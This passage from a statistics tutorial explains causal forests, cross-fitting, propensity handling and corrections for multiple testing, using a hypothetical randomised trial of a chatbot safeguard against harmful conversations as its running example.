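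Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds usually worked better than two, since each model then learns from more data. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) recommends two, perhaps because online experiments are so large that half the data is enough. Forests require less computation than refitting a model for each fold. Each tree uses only some of the users, so the analyst can predict for a user by averaging the trees grown without that person.

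Ahrens and colleagues measured the effect of skipping cross-fitting in a related problem, where the analyst estimates an effect using 200 instruments (variables that influence the treatment and affect the outcome only through it). The true effect was zero, and all the methods were orthogonal. Boosted trees without cross-fitting were off by 0.37 on average, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained zero in 1,000 simulated datasets. With cross-fitting, the average error was −0.02, and the intervals contained zero 96% of the time.

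### What remains when assignment is random

Most of the literature recommends orthogonality for observational data, where people with certain traits are more likely to get the treatment and nobody knows exactly how much more likely. The company's trial is different. It made the assignments itself, so it knows that e = 0.5, and Sverdrup and colleagues advise analysts of experiments to give the software the known probabilities instead of estimating them. The error b is then zero for everyone, and so is the bias, however bad m̂ is. (Cross-fitting is still necessary, since the −1.5 above came from an analysis with the correct propensity.)

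A bad m̂ does make the estimate less precise. Suppose the model shrinks its predictions halfway to the average, to 4 for heavy users and 2 for light ones. The estimate is then −1 if the safeguard group has three heavy users and −3 if it has one. These errors cancel out on average and are half as large as those of the raw difference. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) describes the same pattern for the R-learner at e = 0.5: if m̂ is close to zero, the R-learner's predictions are much like those of a simpler method with no outcome model, and a good m̂ makes them more stable.

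In *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a related estimator, which adjusts for cross-fitted predictions of the outcome, on 48 metrics that Facebook commonly monitors. Its variance was over 70% lower than that of the raw difference, equivalent to having more than three times as many users. Adjusting only for each user's earlier value of the same metric achieved most of this reduction, and the estimator's variance was about 19% lower than with that simpler adjustment.

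A company studying harmful conversations should expect much less. Suppose half its users have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, and m̂ predicts both exactly. The variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, while the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Predicting each user's risk perfectly removes under 3% of the variance and narrows the confidence interval by about 1.4%, because whether a person at 15% risk comes to harm is still mostly chance.

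Subtracting m̂ also makes it less likely that differences in baseline risk will appear as differences in effect when an algorithm searches for subgroups. Suppose the company has recorded whether each of the eight users signed up on a weekday, which has nothing to do with harm. The weekday group happens to contain two heavy users with the safeguard (4 and 4) and two light users without it (2 and 2), so the raw effect there is +2. The other group has a heavy and a light user with the safeguard (4 and 0) and a heavy and a light user without it (6 and 2), so its raw effect is −2. An algorithm searching for differences in raw effect would split on sign-up day and report that the safeguard harms people who joined on weekdays. With residuals, the estimate is −2 in both groups, so the algorithm would not split on sign-up day. A causal forest applies Robinson's formula to weighted sets of similar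 users, so it benefits in the same way.

Simulations appear to disagree about how much this subtraction, called centring, helps in a randomised trial. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) compared causal forests with and without it. In the simulation with random assignment, m(x) was zero for everyone, so there was no baseline risk to subtract, and centring made almost no difference: with 800 people and ten covariates, the mean squared error was 0.087 with it and 0.085 without.

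In *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?*, Dandl, Haslinger and colleagues (2022) simulated randomised trials in which baseline outcomes varied with the covariates. A forest that didn't centre the outcome had a mean squared error 47% to 73% higher than the same forest with centred outcomes, even though both modelled baseline differences inside their trees. The simulated outcomes were continuous and quite predictable, so this gain from centring is closer to the best case than to what a company would see with a rare harm.

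### When the propensity matters again

Suppose the company wanted to protect heavy users first, so it gave the safeguard to each heavy user with probability 0.75 and to each light user with probability 0.25. The same eight outcomes would then be expected rather than bad luck. The expected outcome m is 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 for heavy users and 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 for light users. With the correct propensities, the products add up to −3 and the squares to 1.5, so the estimate is −2. If an analyst uses 0.5 for everyone, the products still add up to −3 but the squares add up to 2, so the estimate is −1.5.

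| Expected outcome used | Propensity used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (4.5 and 1.5) | Correct (0.75 and 0.25) | −2 |
| 3 for everyone | Correct (0.75 and 0.25) | −2 |
| Correct (4.5 and 1.5) | 0.5 for everyone | −1.5 |
| 3 for everyone | 0.5 for everyone | 0 |

The bias formula gives the same numbers. In the third row, a is zero and b is 0.25 in size, so the bias is 2 × 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.5. In the last row, both errors are present, their product adds another 1.5 to the bias, and the estimate is no better than the raw difference. A larger trial would not remove the bias in either row.

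Something like this happened in the voting trial, even though the calls were assigned at random. The experimenters randomised separately by state and by how competitive the election was, so some people were much more likely than others to get a call. According to Nie and Wager, an analysis that ignores this puts the effect of a call on turnout at 4%, whereas one that accounts for it shows with high confidence that the effect is below 1% in either direction.

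A company can easily create the same problem with a staged rollout. Suppose 10,000 users join a trial in the first week and another 10,000 in the second, and the company gives a safeguard to 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Heavy users log in more often, so they join first. The risk of harm is 20% in the first group and 5% in the second, and the safeguard has no effect. Of the 6,000 users with the safeguard, 450 (7.5%) come to harm, compared with 2,050 (14.6%) of the 14,000 without it, so the safeguard seems to cut harm nearly in half.

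The company can avoid this by recording the week each user joined as a covariate and setting e to 0.1 for the first week and 0.5 for the second. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Li, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same approach for trials that randomise whole clinics or communities with unequal probabilities. If the effect differs between the two weeks, a single slope still does not estimate the average treatment effect, because the regression weights each user by e(1 − e). This weight is 0.09 in the first week and 0.25 in the second, so the slope mostly reflects the users who joined in the second week.

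Opt-outs are harder to handle because users decide whether to keep the safeguard on. Suppose that the 20% of users who would switch it off have a 30% risk of harm, everyone else has a 5% risk, and the safeguard again does nothing. If the analyst drops the people who opted out, the harm rate is 5% in the safeguard group and 10% in the comparison group. The propensity to keep the safeguard on is unknown. Orthogonality only helps with recorded traits, and this propensity may depend on things the company never recorded, such as how distressed someone was that day.

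Dandl and colleagues recommend analysing trials by intention to treat, which means comparing users by what the company assigned them, regardless of what they did afterwards. The known propensity then still applies. But this estimates the effect of offering the safeguard, so a group in which many people opt out may show a weak effect even if the safeguard works well for those who keep it.

The company can also lose outcome data, for example when a reminder annoys people into deleting their accounts. If a fifth of heavy users with the reminder leave and no heavy users without it do, the propensity among the heavy users who remain falls from 0.5 to 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44. The company can correct for this by using 0.44, as long as those who left had the same risk as the heavy users who stayed. If the users at highest risk left, the reminder will appear to protect people when it has only driven them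 away, and adjusting for the recorded covariates will not fix that. The company should therefore compare the share of missing outcomes in the two arms, within each kind of user, before it looks at any effects.

### Multiple testing

Orthogonality does not prevent false positives from multiple testing. Suppose the safeguard has the same effect on everyone and the company knows m and e exactly. If it tests 100 traits for a difference in effect, each at the 5% level, about five will still look significant. A better m̂ shrinks the differences that arise between groups by chance, but it shrinks their standard errors by the same proportion, so just as many cross the threshold.

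## How a causal forest searches for differences in effect

Testing one trait at a time also misses groups defined by a combination of traits, such as young people who live alone. A causal forest searches for combinations by growing thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts users by a series of yes-or-no questions about their covariates, such as "over three hours a day?" and "lives alone?". Users with the same answers end up in the same leaf.

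For the trial of 40,000 users, the standard algorithm would

1. compute each user's residuals, Y − m̂ and W − e, with cross-fitting;
2. draw a random subsample of, say, 20,000 users;
3. divide the subsample at random into a splitting half and an estimation half, with 10,000 users in each;
4. grow a tree using only the outcomes of the splitting half;
5. sort the users in the estimation half into the leaves of that tree;
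6. repeat steps 2 to 5 for a few thousand trees;
7. for any description x, weight users by how often they share a leaf with x, and run Robinson's regression with those weights.

### Choosing the splits

Each tree starts with the whole splitting half in one node. For every covariate and every possible cut-point, the algorithm compares the estimated effects on the two sides. Athey and colleagues score a split by

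Δ = (n₁n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users on each side and n is their total. The algorithm makes the split with the highest score, treats each side as a new node, and carries on until the nodes are too small to divide. The first factor favours even splits. It is 0.25 for a split down the middle and 0.0475 for one that separates 5% of users from the rest.

Estimating two new effects for every candidate split would be slow. Athey and colleagues instead estimate the effect once for the whole node, τ̂ₚ, and give each user a label:

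ρ = (W − e) × [(Y − m) − (W − e)τ̂ₚ] / A

Here A is the average of (W − e)² in the node. (The full formula also subtracts the node's average from each residual.) A positive label means the user's outcome suggests an effect above the node's average. An ordinary regression tree can then find the split whose two sides differ most in average label, with a single pass through the data for each covariate. In the earlier example of eight users, where the safeguard prevented two harmful conversations for everyone, all the labels are zero and no split scores above zero.

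In a real trial, chance alone gives every split a positive score. Suppose one yes-or-no trait marks the group in World B. Without noise, splitting on it scores 0.05 × 0.95 × 4.2², or about 0.84. With all 40,000 users, a trait unrelated to the effect scores about 0.08 on average. But a tree chooses its splits with only 10,000 users, which raises that average to about 0.33. If the company has also recorded 20 unrelated traits, the highest-scoring one typically scores about 1.5. The right trait then gives the best first split in only about three trees out of ten, compared with about eight out of ten if each tree used all 40,000 users.

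This is one reason to grow many trees. A tree that first splits on the wrong trait may still split on the right one further down, and other trees will split on the right one first. More trees do not solve the problem completely, because all the subsamples come from the same 40,000 users. A trait that looks important by luck in the whole trial will also look important in many of the subsamples.

Splitting only on differences in effect may not be the best way to estimate effects. In simulated randomised trials by Dandl and colleagues, forests that did this had mean squared errors 9% to 17% higher than forests that also split on differences in baseline outcomes. The outcome was already centred for both kinds of forest, so the extra splits probably removed baseline differences that the centring model had missed.

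### Honesty

The split with the highest score exaggerates the difference in effect because it was chosen for having a large estimated difference. If half of all users have the trait that scored highest by chance, a score of 1.5 means that the estimated effects for users with and without it are 2.4 points apart. The true difference is zero, so a tree that used these estimates would show a difference that is only noise.

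Researchers call a tree honest if it uses one group of users to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects in the leaves. The estimation half did not influence the choice of the lucky trait, so the expected difference among those 10,000 users is zero. The tree still contains a useless split, but the estimates on either side of it are no longer exaggerated.

Each tree uses half its data to place splits and the other half to estimate effects, so neither task uses the full sample. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2017) argue that the forest as a whole wastes no data, because it draws new halves for every tree and each user eventually serves in both roles. This reuse also weakens the protection that comes from separating the roles. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) point out that the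 roles are separate within each tree but not across the forest, since a user whose outcome helps to place a split in one tree helps to estimate effects in another.

### From shared leaves to an estimate

Write L_b(x) for the estimation users who fall in the same leaf as x in tree b. Each of them gets an equal share of that tree's weight, and everyone else gets zero. User i's final weight is the average over all B trees:

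αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{i is in L_b(x)} / |L_b(x)|

The weights add up to 1. The estimated effect at x is Robinson's formula with these weights in it:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)²

For example, a forest might have two trees, with harmful conversations per month as the outcome. In the first tree, x shares a leaf with users A and B, and in the second, with A, B, C and D.

| User | Y − m | W − e | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | α(x) |
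|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the safeguard | −1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| B, without it | 1 | −0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| C, with the safeguard | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| D, without it | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.125 |

The numerator is −0.25 and the denominator is 0.25, so the estimate is −1. A and B alone would give −2, and C and D alone would give +2. The forest gives A and B three times as much weight because they resemble x in more trees.

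Older methods also average over similar people, but the analyst has to define "similar" in advance. With many covariates, few people closely match anyone else on all of them. A forest learns from the data which covariates matter for the effect and gives little weight to the others.

### Three versions of the method

The name "causal forest" covers several algorithms. In Wager and Athey's original, each tree takes the difference in mean outcomes between the two arms in a leaf, without subtracting m or e, and the forest averages these differences over the trees. For observational data, Wager and Athey also offer a version that chooses splits by predicting who gets the treatment, without using the outcomes.

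Athey and colleagues released the algorithm described above, the generalized random forest, as the software package grf. It subtracts m and e once, before growing any trees, and uses the trees only to produce weights for a single regression at x. The weighting matters because an effect estimated from a handful of users can be biased as well as noisy, and averaging many biased estimates does not remove the bias.

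In simulations with random assignment, 800 people and 20 covariates, the original forest had a mean squared error of 0.205, compared with 0.092 for the generalized forest without centring. With 1,600 people, the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.071 and 0.052. The two forests differ mainly in how they score splits and combine trees, so those changes must account for most of the improvement.

Oprescu, Syrgkanis and Wu (2019), in *Orthogonal Random Forest for Causal Inference*, estimate the nuisance functions locally instead of once for everybody. A single model for m has low error on average over all users but may be inaccurate near a particular x. Their algorithm therefore fits new nuisance models inside each node when it chooses a split, and again at each x, giving more weight to similar people. They designed it to estimate how an effect varies with a few traits while controlling for many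 others. For example, they used it to estimate how the effect of orange juice prices on sales varied with local income, controlling for many other variables. In their experiments it was more accurate than three variants of the generalized forest. A company that randomised its own trial has less to gain from this method, because it already knows e and errors in m can only add noise.

The Python package EconML includes the class CausalForestDML. The analyst picks any machine-learning methods to estimate m and e, and the software computes the residuals with cross-fitting, then grows an honest forest on them. Like grf, it residualises once for all users.

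Published research relies almost entirely on grf. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) reviewed 133 peer-reviewed papers, mostly in economics and health. Among those that named their software, only seven did not use grf, and one used EconML. EconML may be more common in companies. It had about four times as many stars as grf on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Rehill takes as a rough sign of industry use.

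### What the confidence intervals cover

Wager and Athey developed the causal forest partly in response to the fear that researchers will search for subgroups with extreme effects and report only those. They wanted a method that could search freely and still give valid confidence intervals. Their central theorem says that, in large samples,

(τ̂(x) − τ(x)) / σₙ(x) is approximately a standard normal variable

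where σₙ(x) is the standard error at x. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate then contains the true effect about 95% of the time. Athey and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the generalized forest. The main conditions are that

- the trees are honest;
- each split leaves at least a fixed share α of the node's users on each side;
- every covariate always has some minimum chance of being the next one to split on;
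- average outcomes with and without the safeguard change smoothly with the covariates;
- users of every kind have a real chance of landing in either arm, which randomisation ensures;
- the subsample size s grows with the number of users n, but more slowly, as n^β with β between a minimum β_min and 1.

Under the last condition, the guarantee is weak when there are many covariates. Wager and Athey's minimum for d covariates is

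β_min = 1 − [1 + (d/π) × log(1/α) / log(1/(1 − α))]⁻¹

where π is at most 1 and measures how evenly the trees choose among covariates. With 20 covariates, α = 0.2 and π = 1, β_min is about 0.993. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to s/n, so under the theorem it shrinks no faster than about n^(−0.007), and doubling the number of users would narrow the interval by only about 0.2%. Real forests usually do better. The formula comes from worst-case limits on the bias, and Wager and Athey expect that a smaller minimum would do when only a few covariates matter.

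To estimate the standard error, grf grows its trees in small groups called "little bags". All the trees in a bag draw on the same random half of the users. If the bags' estimates differ by more than the differences between trees within a bag would explain, the forest's estimate depends heavily on which users happened to be in the trial.

This procedure measures sampling error but not bias, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem removes bias by assuming there is enough data for every leaf to contain only very similar people. Suppose only 40% of the trees in World B separate the group from everyone else. The expected estimate for its members is then roughly 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2), or −0.4 points. An interval around −0.4 could easily exclude the true effect of +2, and the company would then conclude that the safeguard mildly helps people it harms.

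A forest's estimates are also likely to be biased at the edges of the data. Athey and colleagues note that the estimates can flatten out there even when the true effect keeps changing, because a person at the edge has neighbours on only one side. If a reminder becomes more harmful the longer people use a chatbot, the forest will tend to understate the harm to the heaviest users.

Even with no bias at all, the theorem covers only an x that the company fixed in advance. A company looking for failures will want to read the interval for the kind of user with the worst estimate. Suppose the forest gives independent estimates for 100 kinds of user in World A, each with a standard error of 1 point. The true effect is −2 for all of them, but the highest estimate will be about +0.5 on average, with an interval from about −1.5 to 2.5. In 92% of such trials, the interval around the highest estimate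 lies entirely above the true effect. Every one of the 100 intervals has the promised 95% coverage. The problem comes from choosing which one to read after seeing the estimates. (A real forest's estimates for similar users move together, so the effective number is smaller than the number of descriptions, but the selection works in the same way.)

### Accuracy at the worst point

A guarantee for the worst-estimated kind of user would have to limit the largest error over all user descriptions. In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026) proved that single causal trees can do very badly by this measure even in what should be the easiest setting, where assignment is random, the effect is the same for everyone, and the covariates don't influence the outcome.

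For honest trees, the theorem is that for any b between 0 and 1, the probability that the largest error exceeds a constant times n^(−b/2) stays above another constant times b, however large the trial. With b = 0.1, n^(−b/2) halves only when the number of users grows about a million-fold. The lower bound on the probability shrinks with b, so the theorem implies only that some share of trees, not necessarily most, will have errors this large no matter how much data there is.

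The search for splits causes this. When the effect is constant, every score is noise, and a very uneven split has the same average score as an even one. But moving a cut-point from 1% of users to 2% doubles the smaller group, so the noise in the score is nearly all new, whereas moving it from 49% to 50% changes almost nothing. The search therefore has many more independent chances of finding a high score near the ends of a covariate's range, and the winning split often cuts off a tiny group there.

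Honesty does not fix this, because the half of the data used for estimation also has few users in that tiny group. In the theorems, honesty improves the rate only by a factor of √(log log n), which is about 1.5 for 40,000 users and 1.7 for a billion.

A tree can have this fault and still look accurate on average. Suppose a tree in World A has one split, which separates 20 of its 10,000 estimation users from the rest. The standard error is 12.8 points for those 20 users and 0.57 points for the others. The root mean squared error over all 10,000 is only about 0.8 points, so a company that checked average accuracy would see little sign of the fault.

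Cattaneo and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 people, two covariates and no effect for anyone. Errors were smallest for people in the middle of the covariate ranges and grew towards the edges, and deeper trees made them larger. The researchers found the same pattern with real covariates from a large American job-training experiment, after shuffling the covariates within each arm to break any link with the outcomes. In a chatbot trial, the people at the edges would include the youngest users, the most isolated and those who use the chatbot most, who are often the users a company most wants to know about.

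These theorems are compatible with the ones about forests. They concern single trees that can split anywhere as long as neither side is empty, while the forest theorems require each split to leave a minimum share of users on both sides. That requirement, which a setting in grf can enforce, rules out the lopsided splits that cause the problem. Averaging also helps, since one leaf with an extreme estimate has little effect on the average of thousands of trees.

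This defence is reasonable, but the balance rule makes small groups, like the one in World B, harder to find. If each side of a split must keep at least 20% of the users in a node, a tree cannot begin by splitting on a yes-or-no trait that only 5% of users have. It can use that trait only after other splits have produced a node where the trait is more common. A looser rule lets the tree isolate the group directly but also allows more splits that separate equally small groups by chance. Cattaneo and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how the estimates of trees or forests are distributed without such a rule. Until someone does, the theoretical case for the intervals depends on it.

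### Whether honesty is worth its cost

Hou and Fernández-Loría studied the average accuracy of whole forests, not the worst case. Honesty is the default in both grf and EconML. It reduces overfitting but leaves fewer users for choosing splits, so an honest tree is more likely to miss a real difference.

Researchers compared honest and non-honest forests on 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition. The datasets combined real data on infants with simulated outcomes, and each had 4,802 people and 58 covariates. The researchers reassigned the treatment at random, tuned both kinds of forest on 4,000 people, and measured their errors on the other 802. They dropped 496 datasets in which neither forest passed a test for heterogeneity.

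The non-honest forest was more accurate in about three quarters of the remaining 7,004 datasets. Where effects varied most relative to the noise, an honest forest needed up to 27% more data to be equally accurate. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, the honest forest was more accurate and could match the non-honest forest with about 7% less data. The gap in accuracy tended to be larger, though, when the non-honest forest was the less accurate of the two.

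A trial of a safeguard against a rare harm is likely to resemble the datasets with the weakest signal. Hou and Fernández-Loría measure signal by dividing the variance of the true effects by the variance of the noise in the outcomes. In World B this ratio is only about 0.001. The company's larger sample would partly offset the weak signal, but given these results, the company has little reason to switch honesty off. Hou and Fernández-Loría also conclude that where the signal is weak enough for honesty to help, it may be too weak for a causal forest to be the right tool.

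They still recommend honest forests for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, because the theory depends on honesty. A company could grow two forests, one without honesty to predict who benefits and an honest one to measure the uncertainty. The honest forest is the relevant one for a claim that a safeguard harms a particular group.

### From a forest to a named subgroup

A causal forest estimates an effect for every user. To reach a finding that someone can act on, such as "the reminder fails young people who live alone", an analyst has to summarize thousands of these estimates. Rehill found no standard way to do this. The most common approach, used in 58 of the 133 papers, was to plot the estimates against a few important covariates. Another 33 papers showed a histogram of all the estimates, which is of little use on its own because noise would make the estimates vary even if the effect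 were the same for everyone.

Variable importance, which 35 papers reported, measures how often the trees split on each covariate. The version in grf counts splits in the top four levels of each tree, gives more weight to splits nearer the top, and scales the totals to add up to 1. It does not show whether a trait makes the effect better or worse. Correlated traits also share importance, so if the company records both hours of use and messages sent, each may rank below a trait that matters less. Because the scores always add up to 1, some trait ranks first even when the effect is the same for everyone.

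Some analysts then grow a second forest using only the traits with above-average importance, to remove splits on noise. Fourteen papers did this, and they started with fewer covariates than the rest (a median of 11, against 18.5). If a trait looked important by chance, the second forest will reproduce the same chance pattern, because it is grown on the same users, with fewer other traits competing for splits. Honesty within each tree doesn't prevent this, because the analyst chose the traits using everyone's outcomes.

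The best linear projection, used in 12 papers, summarises the effects with a linear regression on a few covariates. The analyst first computes a score for each user:

Γᵢ = τ̂(Xᵢ) + [(Wᵢ − e) / (e(1 − e))] × [Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ) − (Wᵢ − e)τ̂(Xᵢ)]

Each user's score is the forest's estimate of the effect for that user plus a correction based on the user's actual outcome. The analyst then regresses the scores on the chosen covariates. If the company chose the covariates before the trial, the regression involves no further searching, and ordinary confidence intervals apply to the coefficients. If it chose them because they ranked high in variable importance, those intervals are too narrow.

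A linear summary can also hide a group that a combination of traits defines. Suppose 25% of users live alone, 20% are under 25, the two traits are independent, and the group in World B consists of the 5% who have both. The best linear fit is

τ(x) ≈ −2.41 + 0.84 × (lives alone) + 1.05 × (under 25)

For a young person who lives alone, this gives an effect of about −0.5 points, while the true effect is +2. Both coefficients correctly indicate less benefit, but the fitted line predicts that the safeguard helps every kind of user.

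A shallow decision tree can describe this group exactly by splitting first on one trait and then on the other. Fifteen papers used a single tree to present their results. Some fitted a new tree to the data, others picked a typical tree from the forest, and one seems to have picked a tree at random. An analyst can also fit a small tree to the forest's estimates, which tends to be more stable than fitting one to raw outcomes. A tree is the clearest summary of who is at risk, but it also involves the most searching. With 20 yes-or-no traits, an analyst can define 40 groups using one trait and 760 using two, and cut-points for age or hours of use add more. The finished tree shows only a few of these groups and gives no sign of the rest.

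Trying several summaries adds another selection step. If an analyst looks at the importance ranking, the linear projection and two or three trees, then reports the one with the most striking group, the standard errors don't account for that choice.

Testing the named group on new users deals with all of these choices at once. Rehill considers it redundant to split the data between training and estimation, because grf already predicts each user's effect from trees grown without that user's data. He makes an exception for analysts who want to know the value of a policy derived from the forest. He also accepts that analysts who group users by estimated effect need held-out data to measure the effects in those groups.

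Testing a subgroup on the same data the forest used to find it can falsely confirm a difference in effect. Suppose 100 similar users in World A happen to include an unlucky cluster of harms among those with the safeguard. Each user's effect is estimated from trees built without that user's outcome, but leaving out one user barely changes the estimate from the other 99, so all 100 get a high estimated effect. If the company then compares the two arms within this group, the same cluster of harms will appear to confirm the finding.

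## How searching many subgroups produces false findings

A search for users whom a safeguard fails can cover thousands of groups, even if the company has recorded only twelve yes-or-no traits. Each trait defines two groups, users who have it and users who don't, which makes 24. There are 66 ways to choose two traits, and each pair defines four groups, such as "under 25 and lives alone" and "under 25 and lives with others", which adds 264. The 220 ways to choose three traits, with eight groups each, add another 1,760, for a total of 2,048 groups.

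Numerical traits add more possible subgroups, because the analyst also has to choose where to cut them. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, describe a search that cuts each such trait at its mean, median and quartiles and combines at most two conditions. This gives up to 136 groups with only age and hours of use, and would give up to 4,656 with twelve numerical traits.

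Suppose the safeguard works equally well for everyone, and the company runs an interaction test on each group at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding in m tests is

1 − 0.95^m

which is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. Testing all 2,048 groups would produce about 102 false findings on average.

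### What a flagged group is worth

Suppose the company tests 101 groups of about 2,000 users. One is the group that the safeguard harms in World B, and in the other 100 the safeguard works normally. The interaction test has an 84% chance of flagging the real group, and on average it also flags five of the others. The share of flagged groups that are real is therefore about

0.84 / (0.84 + 5) ≈ 14%

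Roughly six in seven flagged groups are false positives, even though each was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the company ignores groups where the safeguard seems to work unusually well, it removes half of the false flags, and about 25% of the remaining flags are real.

The company would get far fewer false flags if it tested for outright harm, flagging a group only when the interval for its own effect lies above zero. In World A, where the true effect is −2 points for everyone, a search through 100 independent groups of 2,000 users has only about a 2% chance of producing such a flag. But this test would detect the real group in World B only about 30% of the time. The low rate of false flags also depends on the safeguard working. If the safeguard did nothing for anyone, the same search would falsely report harm in at least one group 92% of the time.

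### Two ways to count errors

Write R for the number of groups that the company declares to be different, and V for the number of those declarations that are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding:

P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of findings that are false:

E[V / R], counting V / R as zero when R = 0

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the second measure because they thought that guarding against even one error was often needlessly strict. One of their examples is a trial that leads to a separate recommendation for each subgroup, where researchers may accept a small share of wrong recommendations to get more right ones. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, searched for groups who gain from going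 to college. They similarly argue that when there are many groups, controlling the family-wise error rate can leave researchers with few findings.

The right choice depends on what the company will do with the results. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, recommend the family-wise rate for researchers who will pick a treatment from the current experiment alone, and the FDR for researchers who are screening candidates for further study. By that standard, the company could use the FDR to choose groups for a second trial, but should use the family-wise rate when deciding whether to take the safeguard away from anyone.

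In World A the two rates are equal. Every finding there is false, so V / R is 1 whenever the company declares a finding.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups, the company declares a difference only if the p-value is at or below 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

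Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to get the same protection with more power:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / m. If it is larger, stop and declare nothing.
3. Otherwise declare that finding and compare the next p-value with 0.05 / (m − 1), the one after that with 0.05 / (m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

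In Holm's example with ten hypotheses, four are true, four are wildly false and two are moderately false. Bonferroni's method detects both moderately false ones 44% of the time, and Holm's method detects both 57% of the time.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q, such as 5%:

1. Sort the p-values as before.
2. Compare the p-value in position i with q × i / m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its limit.
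4. Declare that finding and every finding before it, including any that missed their own limits.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial compared 15 kinds of event after treatment, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. These are the five smallest:

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
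|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods both yield three findings, on allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini-Hochberg adds a fourth, that fewer patients given one of the treatments died in hospital.

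A company with a single failing group gains little from the newer procedures. All three compare the smallest p-value with the same limit, and Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg become more generous only once there are other findings. The cost of a wide search is therefore close to what Bonferroni's limit implies:

| Independent tests | Chance of a false finding if all effects are equal and the company makes no correction | Bonferroni limit | Chance of detecting the group in World B at that limit |
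|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 84% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 29% |
| 2,048 | almost 100% | 0.000024 | 10% |

With the correction for 101 tests, about 86% of flagged groups would be real, up from 14%, but the company would miss the failing group in about seven trials out of ten. More users would restore the lost power. To test all 2,048 groups and still have an 84% chance of detecting the real one, the company would need about 125,000 users, only roughly three times as many as it has.

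### Overlap between groups

These calculations treat the tests as independent, but the groups in a real search share users. With twelve traits, each user belongs to 298 of the 2,048 groups. If a few young users who live alone happen to come to harm with the safeguard, they make it look worse for "under 25", "lives alone" and dozens of narrower groups at once.

Overlap between groups does not change the average number of false findings, but it makes them occur together. In the extreme case, the company's 100 groups would all be the same group under different names. The company would then have a 95% chance of no false findings and a 5% chance of 100. The average is still five, but the chance of at least one falls from 99.4% to 5%. Real searches fall somewhere in between. A company that finds bad results in ten overlapping groups should therefore not count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

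Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid however much the subgroups overlap, though they are stricter than necessary when groups share many users. The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence, where a high result on one test makes high results on the others more likely. One-sided interaction tests can easily break this condition. If the safeguard seems to work worse than average for users under 25, it must seem to work better than average for everyone else, so a high result on one group's test means a low result on the other's.

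For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure controls the FDR under any dependence if the analyst replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For 2,048 tests, the sum is about 8.2, so an analyst who wants an FDR of 5% has to run the procedure at 0.61%. In the heart attack trial, the sum is about 3.3, and the finding on deaths in hospital would no longer be significant.

Overlap between groups also makes it harder to say what counts as a false finding. If the failing group in World B is again the users under 25 who live alone, and they make up a quarter of all users under 25, the average effect for everyone under 25 is about −1.2 points, compared with −2.2 for older users. A flag on "under 25" is correct about the averages, but it would mislead the company about the three quarters of young users for whom the safeguard works normally. Near-copies of a real group can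 also make the share of false findings misleadingly low. If a list contains 19 variations on the failing group and one entirely false group, only 5% of its findings are false, but the list describes just two distinct problems, and one of them isn't real.

### The winner's curse

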